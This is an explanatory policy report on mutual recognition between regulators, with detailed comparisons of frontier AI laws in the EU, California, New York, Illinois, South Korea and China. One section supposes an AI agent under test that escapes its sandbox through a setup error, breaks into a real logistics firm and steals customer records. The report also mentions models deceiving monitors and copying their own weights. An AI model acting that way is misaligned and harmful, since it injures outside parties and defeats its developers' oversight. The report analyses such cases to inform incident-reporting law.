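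Seven criteria replaced the 30. An authority must have the legal power to inspect. It must also manage conflicts of interest, evaluate and reduce risks, oversee the factories in its territory, have and use sufficient resources, employ trained inspectors and be able to protect the public from bad drugs. Some are as vague as the old ones; "sufficient resources", for example, is no more precise than "appropriate staffing".

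The evidence improved. Each European authority had to send the FDA a fixed set of documents, which included four inspection reports, its inspectors' training records, a list of its factories, a questionnaire on conflicts of interest and the report of an audit that the FDA had been invited to observe. The auditors checked 78 indicators, based on those of an international network of inspectors. The FDA had 70 days to decide once it had a translation of everything. It assessed each country separately, because EU law leaves national authorities some discretion in how they work.

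The two sides still didn't agree on what to call the result. The FDA finds an authority "capable", while the EU finds it "equivalent". This has done no obvious harm, because both use the same seven criteria.

The annex would also lapse if, by 15 July 2019, the FDA had not assessed every national authority that had sent its documents on time. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), the FDA recognised the last authority, Slovakia's, on 11 July 2019, four days before the deadline. It did not finish assessing the authorities for veterinary medicines until May 2026, and human vaccines are still outside the arrangement.

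The FDA requires each authority recognised under the new annex to be audited every five or six years. Either side can suspend an authority but must give its reasons. Each side may still inspect factories in the other's territory, though both have agreed that this should be exceptional.

### Clearing houses and the margin dispute

A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a financial contract and pays if one of them cannot. To protect itself, it collects a deposit, called initial margin, which has to cover the losses that could build up while the clearing house closes out a defaulted firm's positions.

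European and American regulators both required margin, but calculated it differently for clients of firms that trade through a clearing house. The European rule assumed that closing out positions would take two days, and let clients' opposite positions offset each other. The American rule assumed one day, but counted each client's position separately. These rules are usually called "two-day net" and "one-day gross", according to Mondaq.

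A two-day margin requirement is not always stricter than a one-day requirement. Suppose a firm has two clients who trade the same contract, and a bad day costs $1,000 per contract. If price changes on different days are independent, a comparably bad two-day period costs about $1,414 per contract, which is $1,000 times the square root of two. If client A has bought 100 contracts, the margin depends on client B's position.

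| Client B's position | One-day gross margin | Two-day net margin | Higher margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought 60 | $160,000 | $226,000 | Two-day net |
| Sold 10 | $110,000 | $127,000 | Two-day net |
| Sold 60 | $160,000 | $57,000 | One-day gross |
| Sold 100 | $200,000 | $0 | One-day gross |

In the third row, the American rule counts 160 contracts at $1,000 each. Under the European rule, B's 60 sales cancel 60 of A's purchases, which leaves 40 contracts at $1,414 each.

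More generally, let *G* be the total number of contracts the clients hold and *N* the number left after opposite positions cancel out. The two-day net rule requires more margin only if √2 × *N* is greater than *G*, so *N* must be more than about 71% of *G*. Here, the two rules require the same margin when B has sold about 17 contracts.

Each rule has a sensible reason. A clearing house may well need two days to sell a large position in a falling market. Collecting margin separately for each client makes it easier for another firm to take over client B if the firm that served both clients collapses. If B leaves under the European rule, the clearing house could be left with A's 100 contracts and no margin for them.

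The disagreement kept the EU from recognising American clearing houses. The two sides settled it on 10 February 2016, after more than three years of talks, according to a press release from the CFTC, the American derivatives regulator (*The U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the European Commission*, 2016).

The EU accepted the American system on certain conditions. American clearing houses had to collect two days of margin on their members' own positions in exchange-traded contracts, according to the joint statement by the CFTC and the European Commission. These positions involve no separate clients to count, so a one-day rule is weaker than a two-day rule. The EU therefore insisted on its own rule for members' own positions, but accepted the American rule for client positions, where neither rule was always stricter.

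Clearing houses also needed measures to stop their margin models from sharply increasing the money required in a crisis, and enough resources to survive the default of two of their largest members. American farm contracts traded and cleared in the United States were exempt because they matter to American farmers and have few links with the rest of the financial system.

Each side also made a change of its own. In March 2016 the CFTC allowed European clearing houses registered with it to meet certain American requirements by following EU rules. Commissioner Giancarlo supported the decision in *Statement of CFTC Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016). The EU's markets regulator had proposed allowing one-day gross margin in Europe. Mondaq reports that the clearing house would have to know who each client was, recalculate margin at least every hour, and collect it within an hour if the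 new requirement passed certain thresholds. These conditions make a one-day assumption easier to defend because the clearing house would react quickly.

In this case, the EU kept standards from falling to the weaker interpretation by withholding recognition until it got the conditions it wanted. Clearing houses and their customers faced three years of uncertainty as a result. Because margin is a number, both sides could work out exactly where their rules differed, which probably helped.

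### What counted as bank capital

A bank's capital is the money that can absorb its losses before depositors lose anything. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the main financial centres, agreed that international banks must hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The accord set a common minimum and was not a recognition agreement, but a supervisor who lets a foreign bank do business relies to some extent on the ratio the bank reports at home, and so needs to know what that ratio measures.

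Regulators everywhere used the same 8% minimum but defined capital differently. For example, they differed in how they treated a bank's investments in other banks. If those banks fail, the investments lose their value just when the investing bank needs its capital. Under the rules before the 2010 reforms, as reproduced by Better Regulation, banks deducted such investments from their capital "at the discretion of national authorities".

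Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of $1,000 million and capital of $90 million, of which $20 million is invested in other banks' shares. Its capital ratio is 9%, and it passes in a country that doesn't require banks to deduct such investments. A country that does require the deduction subtracts the $20 million from both figures, leaving $70 million of capital against $980 million of assets. The bank's ratio there is 7.1%, and it fails.

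Outsiders could not easily correct for this. CLMR's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Consults on Definition of Capital Disclosure Requirements* notes that during the financial crisis that began in 2007, too little detail and inconsistent reporting often made it hard for supervisors and investors to compare banks in different countries.

Basel III, the Committee's response to the crisis, kept the total at 8% but changed what counted towards it. Common equity, mainly ordinary shares and retained profits, absorbs losses first. Its minimum rose from an effective 2% to 4.5%. The minimum for Tier 1 capital, which absorbs losses while a bank is still operating, rose from 4% to 6%. Banks must hold a further 2.5% in common equity as a buffer, or accept limits on dividends and bonuses. For the bank with $1,000 million of assets, the common equity minimum rose from $20 million to $45 million,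 and the buffer added $25 million.

The reform also gave countries much less discretion over deductions. *Definition of capital in Basel III*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, explains that deductions are now largely the same across countries and mostly apply to common equity. For example, banks must deduct goodwill, the amount they paid for other companies above the value of those companies' assets, because it is worth little in a collapse. Other kinds of capital count only if they can fully absorb losses at the point where the bank would otherwise fail. The Committee also introduced common templates in which banks must list every adjustment, so that foreign supervisors can check the calculation.

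Of the three cases, this one best fits the prediction that protection falls to the weakest reading. Basel III, in the version published by Better Regulation (2011), acknowledges that banks entered the crisis with too little high-quality capital and that countries had defined capital inconsistently. The 2% minimum was low even under a strict definition, so differences between countries explain only part of the shortage. But those differences also hid the shortage, because a bank could report 9% and a supervisor abroad had no quick way to tell how much of that would absorb losses.

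### Australia and New Zealand

The best evidence against the argument comes from the Trans-Tasman arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. A shop in either country can generally sell any product that is legal to sell in the other, even if the product doesn't meet local standards. The two governments assumed that their rules served equivalent aims and listed the exceptions, rather than writing a minimum for each kind of product.

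The scheme has lasted for more than 25 years. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* reports that Australia's Productivity Commission found the scheme had increased trade in goods and was a cheap way to deal with differences between laws.

The arrangement between Australia and New Zealand rests on unusual conditions. The two countries have similar incomes, legal traditions and institutions, and they have had a trade agreement of some kind since 1922. Their regulators trust each other, and New Zealand takes part in the councils where Australia's federal and state governments coordinate policy. The risks are also mostly manageable. If an imported toaster catches fire in a buyer's kitchen, the local regulator hears about it and shops can stop selling that toaster.

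These conditions help, but they can't be the whole explanation. The United States and Canada also have similar incomes and legal traditions, and they trade far more with each other, yet they never attempted anything like this. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* points to a domestic cause. Australia's states had adopted mutual recognition among themselves in the early 1990s to make the economy more productive, and New Zealand then joined the existing system.

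Even here, the governments relied less on trust where mistakes could be serious. In 2010 they made permanent the exemptions for medicines, hazardous substances, road vehicles, gas appliances and radio equipment. Not every exemption reflects a real danger. The Productivity Commission's *Review of mutual recognition schemes* (2009) had concluded that most gas appliances no longer needed one. For medicines, the review tied the exemption's future to whether New Zealand's parliament would pass a law creating a joint regulator, so the alternative to exclusion was a shared set of rules.

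The arrangement also lets governments write definitions after a problem appears. A government that thinks a product is dangerous can temporarily exempt it from mutual recognition. Ministers from all the governments then decide by two-thirds majority whether to set a common standard and what it should be, and their decision binds every government. This works if the first injuries are few and people notice them soon enough for the ministers to act.

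Some Australian states banned products without starting the mutual recognition scheme's formal process, which left the bans unenforceable. The Productivity Commission has also warned that weak oversight and a growing list of exclusions could slowly reduce the scheme's value.

### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI

Some groups of countries, such as Britain, Canada and Australia, may have similar enough attitudes to risk for mutual recognition. But a wider arrangement would have to include governments that disagree about how much to regulate AI. Marwala's article for the United Nations University contrasts the EU's comprehensive law with a more flexible American approach that puts innovation first, and with China's broader system of state oversight. He asks countries to develop shared definitions of unacceptable AI risks. They would have little need for these if they could assume,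 as Australia and New Zealand did, that their aims were already equivalent.

The medicines annex suggests that regulators need time to build trust. The FDA began observing European audits in 2014 and made its last finding on human medicines in 2019. Drug factories change slowly enough that a five-year-old judgement of their inspectors is still useful. But frontier developers release new models every few months, and a testing body competent to assess one generation may lack the skills or equipment for the next.

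The condition that harm is local and visible fails most clearly. If a criminal uses a badly protected model to attack a hospital abroad, the regulator that approved the model may not learn of the attack, and investigators may not be able to tell whether the criminal used a model, or which one. There may also be no series of small accidents to warn ministers that they need a common standard.

All the trade arrangements above also let a country keep a dangerous product out of its market, but this remedy is much less effective for AI models. It works for a contaminated drug because people are safe if they never take it. Even if a country blocks a model, people abroad can still use it to cause harm there. And if the developer has published the model's weights, no regulator can recall every copy.

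A strict regulator with a large market can make access conditional on better safeguards, and a developer that builds them for one market may decide to use them everywhere. If that regulator accepts a lenient foreign interpretation of the requirements instead, it gives up one of the few ways it has to reduce dangers that start abroad. A strict regulator in a small country may well lose very little by recognising foreign approvals, because its public is exposed to badly protected models either way.

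The small number of frontier developers also makes each mistake more harmful. When a weak assessor approves a faulty toaster, the damage is limited to the people who buy that model. One lenient decision about a leading AI model could affect hundreds of millions of users, and many people who don't use it.

Trust may be enough for harms that affect only the user and show up quickly, such as poor answers in a local language. A country could accept a foreign check and withdraw if complaints rise. For AI help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, regulators would have to agree on what counts as a failure before they recognise each other's approvals, because they might otherwise discover that they disagree only after harm has occurred.

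## What frontier AI laws require today, part by part

The European Union and three American states have passed laws aimed at frontier models. Regulators who want to agree on what counts as a failure will have to start from these laws.

The EU's AI Act sets out its duties on evaluation, "systemic" (large-scale) risks, serious incidents and security only in broad terms. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the detail. Its Safety and Security chapter lists Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake as chairs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as a minimum standard that goes far beyond industry practice.

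Signing the Code is voluntary. According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed this chapter. Meta has not, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Even for signatories, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

In the United States, the California Legislature acted first with its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* followed. New York's governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In July 2026, Illinois's governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315.

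| Component | EU (Act and Code) | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, but the Commission can add or exempt models | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Developers | Any revenue | Most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Harms | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and other systemic risks | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | Same as California | Same as California |
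| Safety framework | Full text to the EU's AI Office, public summary if needed | Public | Public and "in detail" | Public, from 2028 |
| Evaluation | State-of-the-art tests before release | Summary of the assessments under the developer's framework | Same as California | Same as California |
| Security | A stated goal and measures that meet it | Description of the developer's practices | Same as California | Same as California |
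| Incident deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
| Outside check | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | None required | None required | Yearly audit, from 2028 |
| Internal use | Part of continuous risk assessment | Summary to the state, normally every three months | Same as California | Same as California |
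| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, in part |

Summaries of these laws sometimes get the figures wrong. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the usual deadline in Illinois as 15 days, but the statute sets it at 72 hours. Capitol News Illinois puts the state's damage threshold at $1 million instead of the statute's $1 billion.

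### Which models and developers are covered

The European trigger, 10²⁵ FLOP, is a tenth of the American one, 10²⁶. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. On those estimates, the European trigger would cover about 18 models and the American one 3. Both counts go out of date quickly as companies release new models.

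Suppose a company in Texas trains a model with 5×10²⁵ FLOP and offers it in Europe and the United States. In Europe, the company has to meet every duty in the first column of the table unless the Commission exempts the model. Under the three states' laws, the model isn't a frontier model, so the company doesn't have to publish a risk assessment for it or report incidents involving it, no matter how much revenue the company has.

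Under mutual recognition, if the EU accepted compliance with California's law in place of its own, the company would comply without doing anything, because California's law requires nothing of it.

The model could become a frontier model later, because the state laws count computing power used for fine-tuning and other further training. If the company used another 6×10²⁵ FLOP, the total would be 1.1×10²⁶, which is above the trigger. The law is less clear if a second company does the extra training. The California Legislature defined a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". Read literally, this could mean the two companies have produced a frontier model but neither is a frontier developer.

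California's whistleblower rules also cover smaller models. They protect a frontier developer's safety staff who report catastrophic risks from any of its foundation models, a category with no compute threshold. If the Texas company had also trained a larger model, its safety staff in California would be protected when reporting such risks from the smaller one, even though the company would not have to report incidents involving it.

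Some duties also depend on the developer's revenue. Suppose a start-up with revenue of $100 million trains a model with 2×10²⁶ FLOP. In Europe, the main duties still apply, though the Code lets firms that qualify as small give less detail in some reports. In the three states, the start-up must publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents, but it does not need a safety framework. The main penalty clauses in all three state laws apply only to large developers, so the start-up could miss an incident-reporting deadline without risking those fines.

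A developer with worldwide turnover of $20 billion could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. The European Commission can also demand information, seek access to a model or order its recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

These triggers may change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions.

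### The same word for different harms

All three states define "catastrophic risk" in almost identical words. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

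The oversight condition excludes much of what people usually mean by AI-assisted hacking. Suppose a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on several power companies and causes $5 billion in damage. The gang supervised the model throughout, so the attack doesn't meet the states' definition. Under the EU's Code, developers must always assess the risk of "cyber offence", whether or not the model acts alone.

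By contrast, the states count a model's help with weapons as a catastrophic risk even when a person is in charge throughout, if the expected harm is large enough. American and European regulators would therefore find it easier to agree on a minimum threshold for biological weapons than for cyberattacks.

The "single incident" requirement also leaves out harm that builds up over many incidents. A thousand separate attacks that each did $10 million in damage would total $10 billion without meeting the $1 billion test. The EU has no fixed figure. Its Code also covers harmful manipulation, and according to CSIS, its wider list of risks includes threats to fundamental rights.

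The laws also differ on some baselines. The states exclude risks from information that the public can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't defend its model by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same dangerous advice. The Code does allow a comparison with competitors on security. It doesn't require a developer to protect a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of a model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model, but it means that one company's decision to publish weights can lower another company's security duties.

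### What a safety framework commits a developer to

Every large developer in the three states has to publish a safety framework, or will have to once the relevant law applies. The statutes list the same ten topics, including safeguards, security, outside assessors and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" these topics, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" them.

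None of the three laws sets the thresholds. Each developer sets its own in its framework, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company with demanding thresholds takes on more legal risk than one with vague thresholds, because it has made more promises it could break.

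The Code of Practice also lets developers set their own risk levels, but they must justify why the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full capabilities. If the risk isn't acceptable, they may not proceed with development, release or use until they reduce it. CSIS notes that an early version of New York's law also barred developers from releasing high-risk models, but the final text does not.

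Suppose a developer finds that its new model, which lacks adequate safeguards, gives substantial help with making a pathogen. If the developer has signed the Code, it has promised to hold the model back. California requires this only if the developer's own framework does. Otherwise, the developer can release the model as long as it publishes an honest summary of the risk.

The European rule has a weakness too, because the developer is the first judge of what is acceptable, but the AI Office can examine the developer's reasoning. Developers must give it their full frameworks within five business days of approving them, and a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. The report must explain how testers elicited the model's abilities and how they scored the results. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the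 AI Office can ask for more.

By comparison, the states require very little on evaluation. A large developer must summarise the assessments it made under its framework, the results and the extent of any outside involvement. If the framework calls for only one short questionnaire about chemistry, a summary of that questionnaire is enough. The laws do forbid materially false or misleading statements, so the developer couldn't present the questionnaire as a thorough test.

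The public learns more under the state laws than under the Code. The state laws require developers to publish the framework itself, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security. Under the Code, developers publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

On security, the states similarly require developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights. The Code requires developers to name the attackers they intend to stop, including outside groups and insiders, and to adopt measures that would stop them. A developer can replace some of the Code's listed measures with others that achieve the same aim. METR points out that the Code's insider threats include a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company.

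### Outside checks and internal use

Only Illinois requires an audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent firm every year to check whether it has met the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency reports. METR stresses that the audit checks procedure. An auditor could find that a company followed its framework perfectly and still have no view on whether its models are safe. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of firms with both technical knowledge and auditing experience.

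Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside checks but dropped the idea. The EU's Code calls for outside experts to evaluate a model unless it is at least as safe as one that has already passed, or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. The European and Illinois checks can't replace each other, because a European evaluator might test whether a model can help make a weapon, while an auditor in Illinois checks whether the developer ran and disclosed the tests it promised.

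California and New York are more specific than the Code about models that a company uses internally. Both states require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state, but in New York it needs the regulator's agreement. The Code covers internal use as part of a developer's continuous risk assessment but doesn't require an equivalent quarterly summary.

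Illinois is phasing in its requirements. From January 2027, large developers there must summarise the assessments they made under their frameworks, even though the state doesn't require a framework until 2028. They will probably use the frameworks they already publish for California.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also imposes duties on developers of the most powerful models. A decree sets the compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, as in the American states. Developers of models above it must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the life of the system, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

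China's main binding rules on generative AI, the interim measures of August 2023, have no compute threshold. They mainly regulate content, but also cover training data and users' personal information. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A small public chatbot could therefore need an assessment that a much more capable model used only inside a company would not.

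China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is a separate, non-binding document. Earlier versions discuss dangers closer to those in the Western laws, such as help with weapons and loss of human control. A foreign regulator could use the framework to find common definitions but couldn't rely on it for protection, because a Chinese developer can ignore it without breaking the law.

The duties for powerful models in South Korea and California don't apply to the Texas company's model, which was trained with 5×10²⁵ FLOP. In China, the company's duties depend on whether it offers the model to the public there.

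### An agent breaks out of a test

Suppose it is March 2027, and all four sets of Western rules are in force. A large American developer that has signed the EU's Code is testing a new model trained with 3×10²⁶ FLOP, which it plans to release in Europe in May. The test requires the model, working as an agent, to break into a simulated company. Because of a mistake in the setup, the agent reaches the internet, breaks into a real logistics firm and copies its customer records. The developer finds out the next morning. The break-in costs the logistics firm $2 million, and nobody is hurt.

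The three state laws clearly cover the model, even though it is unreleased. The question is whether the event is a "critical safety incident", which all three define in the same four ways.

- **Access to the model's weights:** Someone must access, alter or steal the weights without permission, and death or injury must result. Here, the agent entered another company's systems, and nobody took its weights.
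- **Harm from a catastrophic risk:** The most natural reading requires harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Damage of $2 million is 0.2% of that.
- **Loss of control:** The developer arguably did lose control of the agent, but this counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** The model must deceive its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that simply used an open connection hasn't deceived anyone.

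So the developer probably doesn't have to report the break-in to any of the three states under these laws. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require a report from someone. The states might also learn of it from the next quarterly summary, if the developer's assessment of internal risks covers it.

The EU's Code, by contrast, requires an initial report if a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach. The developer must send it within five days of learning of that involvement. The Code expressly includes cyberattacks and sets no minimum level of damage. The Commission published a template for such reports in November 2025, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service.

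Lawyers dispute whether EU law applies to such a test before the model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, as METR quotes it, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On one reading, this exclusion covers the agent in the test, and the developer has nothing to report until May. This reading is hard to rebut using the Code, because the Act's definitions take priority over the Code's.

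On the other reading, the duties apply throughout the life of a model that the developer intends to sell. The Code of Practice supports this view. It commits developers to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", in which it includes development before release. It also requires a full risk assessment before release, which would make little sense if the rules applied only from the day of release.

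The first reading is closer to the definition's wording, but the second better fits the rules' purpose. Developers that have signed the Code have promised to report either way, so the dispute matters most for developers that haven't signed and for whether the Commission can punish a failure to report.

It is also unclear whether a $2 million data theft counts as a serious incident. The Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to certain harms, such as death, serious harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. It doesn't name cybersecurity breaches, so a lawyer could argue that the theft doesn't qualify. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, adds that the Act doesn't clearly define "incident" or "malfunction". Commission guidance written for high-risk systems suggests that an incident is generally an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, which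 would fit this agent's behavior well.

| Regime | Must the developer report the break-in? | Recipient | Deadline if reportable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes under the Code, but lawyers dispute whether the Act applies before release | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 5 days |
| California | Probably not | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York | Probably not | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
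| Illinois | Probably not | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours |
| South Korea | The Basic Act sets no deadline for reporting such an event | None specified for this event | None |
| China | Not under the generative AI rules, because no public service is involved | None under these rules | None |

If the agent had disguised its activity to get past the developer's monitoring, the fourth definition might apply in all three states. The laws make an exception for tests designed to bring out deception, but this one tested hacking. The developer would still have to judge whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk and, if so, report it within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California.

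If the agent had broken into a hospital and a patient had been injured as a result, the developer would have had to report the event in all three states as a loss of control. If the attack had disabled equipment and put patients in imminent danger without yet injuring anyone, then on a literal reading of the state laws, the developer might not have had to report it until someone was hurt. The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, and imminent danger alone doesn't make it one.

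The reporting periods also start at different times. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. If engineers see strong evidence on Monday but confirm it only on Friday, New York's deadline could pass before the developer thinks California's 15 days have begun.

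The states ask for incident reports that give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain statement. The first European report must also describe the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must update the report at least every four weeks. It must then send a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of the resolution.

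The American laws would therefore not cover this break-in because the harm is too small, and the EU rules might not cover it because it happened too early. If each side relied on the other's reports, both might learn of it only when the model was released. By then, the American developer's report to the AI Office would have to include any test records that materially help to explain a systemic risk, and the record of this break-in surely would.

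### How far the laws agree

CSIS compared nine frameworks, including state bills, the EU's Code, the voluntary commitments from the Seoul summit and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine include risk assessment, risk mitigation and a safety framework that is published in some form, but they differ on which models, companies and harms they cover.

The second half of this finding clearly holds between the EU and the three states. The triggers differ by a factor of ten, and the definitions of harm differ even where they use the same words.

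CSIS's claim that the rules agree on risk mitigation is less well supported. The EU's Code directs developers to hold a model back if they can't make its risks acceptable, while the US states require them to follow whatever safeguards they have promised. CSIS itself observes that the American bills have moved from substantive duties towards disclosure.

The finding is almost reversed among the three states, which agree nearly word for word on what to govern but differ more on how to govern it. New York and Illinois require reports sooner than California does, and they require large developers to register. Only Illinois requires audits. New York's law lacks the whistleblower protections in the other two.

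| Component | Between the three states | Between the states and the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Match | Different triggers |
| Written framework, reviewed yearly | Match, once Illinois's duty begins | Match, though the required content differs |
| Risk report by the time of release | Match | Match in timing; the EU's report is much fuller |
| Harms | Match | Partial match on weapons, name only on cyberattacks |
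| Evaluation and security | Match | Name only |
| Incident reports | Same definition, different deadlines | Name only |
| Summaries on internal use | Match | States only |
| Outside audit of compliance | Illinois only | Illinois only |
| Duty to hold back a model with unacceptable risk | None | EU only |

A New York regulator could accept a Californian framework with few changes, because both states require the same topics. It would have much less reason to accept a Californian incident report, even though both states define an incident the same way, because the report could arrive 12 days after New York's deadline.

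EU and state laws match most closely in requiring a developer to have a written framework, review it at least once a year and report on risk by the time it releases a model. A company can already use much of the same paperwork in both places, but neither regulator can yet assume that the other has asked the same questions about the model or would hear about the same incidents.

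## The "substantially equivalent" test in American state laws

California, New York and Illinois each let developers follow a federal rule instead of a state one if the state finds the federal rule about as strict or stricter. This is the closest thing to a legal test of equivalence for frontier AI, although no state appears to have used it yet.

### How the shortcut works

In California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives reports of critical safety incidents, may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it meets two main conditions set by the Legislature. The federal document's requirements for reporting incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, and the document must be "intended to assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk".

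A developer then declares to Cal OES that it intends to rely on the federal document. After that, the developer is "deemed in compliance" with California's reporting section "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard. Failing to meet that standard also violates California law. The developer can end the arrangement by withdrawing its declaration, and Cal OES must end it by revoking the regulation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions.

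Suppose a federal agency requires reports within 10 days, and California designates that rule. A developer that has declared its reliance on the rule reports an incident on day 12. The report would have been on time under California's own 15-day deadline, but because the developer chose the federal rule, it has violated both that rule and California's law. California's power to fine it is less certain. The penalty clause lists specific failures instead of covering every violation, and the one that fits best is failing to report an incident "as required by" the reporting section. The developer could argue that a report on day 12 met that section, and the state could reply that the section includes the federal deadline for any developer that has chosen it.

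The shortcut also covers guidance, which companies can normally ignore. If a federal agency published voluntary guidance that called for reporting within 48 hours, a developer that relied on it in California would violate state law by missing that deadline. California can therefore make a voluntary federal standard binding, but only on developers that choose to rely on it.

### Where the three laws differ

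New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), follows California's closely. Section 17 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the enacted text of SB 315, has the same structure but requires much more.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's power | "may adopt regulations" | "may adopt regulations" | "shall designate on its website" |
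| Federal incident reporting | "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's | Same | Same |
| Federal approach to catastrophic risk | "intended to assess, detect, or mitigate" it | Same | The same aim, "in ways that are substantially equivalent to this Act" |
| Federal audits | Not needed | Not needed | Independent, and "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's |
| State duties that federal compliance satisfies | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | "this Act" |
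| Copies of federal reports for the state | Not required | Required at the same time | Not required |
| If the federal document no longer qualifies | Agency must revoke its regulation | Same | Agency must update the guidance on its website |

Under New York's copying rule, the state would get every report when the federal government did. This avoids a problem in the other two states. If a developer in California reports an incident only to a federal agency, Cal OES might never see the report. From 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the summary would leave out any that weren't reported to it.

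It is unclear how much of the Illinois Act a developer could stop following once it meets a designated federal standard. Read literally, the Act treats a developer that fully meets the standard as complying with the whole Act, including its whistleblower protections and its duty to register. But the conditions for designation don't cover either of these, so Illinois could designate a federal rule that protects no whistleblowers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) takes the narrower view that federal compliance counts only towards the "corresponding requirements" of the Act. This is the more sensible reading, though the word "corresponding" doesn't appear in the statute. California and New York avoided the question by naming the section or subdivision that federal compliance satisfies.

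The Illinois law also leaves unclear what happens when a federal document stops qualifying. In the other two states, a developer's protection ends when the agency revokes its regulation, but the Illinois law provides only for the developer's own withdrawal. A company that kept following a weakened federal rule might claim that it was still covered, although the state could answer that the rule was no longer designated.

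### Whether Illinois can recognise one part at a time

Suppose the federal government adopted only an incident-reporting rule, identical to Illinois's. Could Illinois designate the federal rule for reporting and keep its other requirements?

Law firms' summaries of the Illinois law differ. In its article on all three states, Morrison Foerster wrote that Illinois permits interoperability for its framework and audit duties "as well as" for incident reporting, which could suggest that the state may recognise each part separately. Wilson Sonsini (2026) reads the law as requiring a federal standard to match on risk assessment and audits too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes audits as an additional condition, as does Morrison Foerster's separate article on the Illinois law.

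The text supports the stricter reading. Illinois may designate only documents that "meet all of the following conditions", and "and" joins the last condition to the rest. Illinois therefore cannot designate a federal reporting rule that has no audit requirement, even if the rule copies the state's reporting section word for word.

The phrase "to the extent that" determines how much credit a developer gets after Illinois has designated a document, but it doesn't affect which documents qualify.

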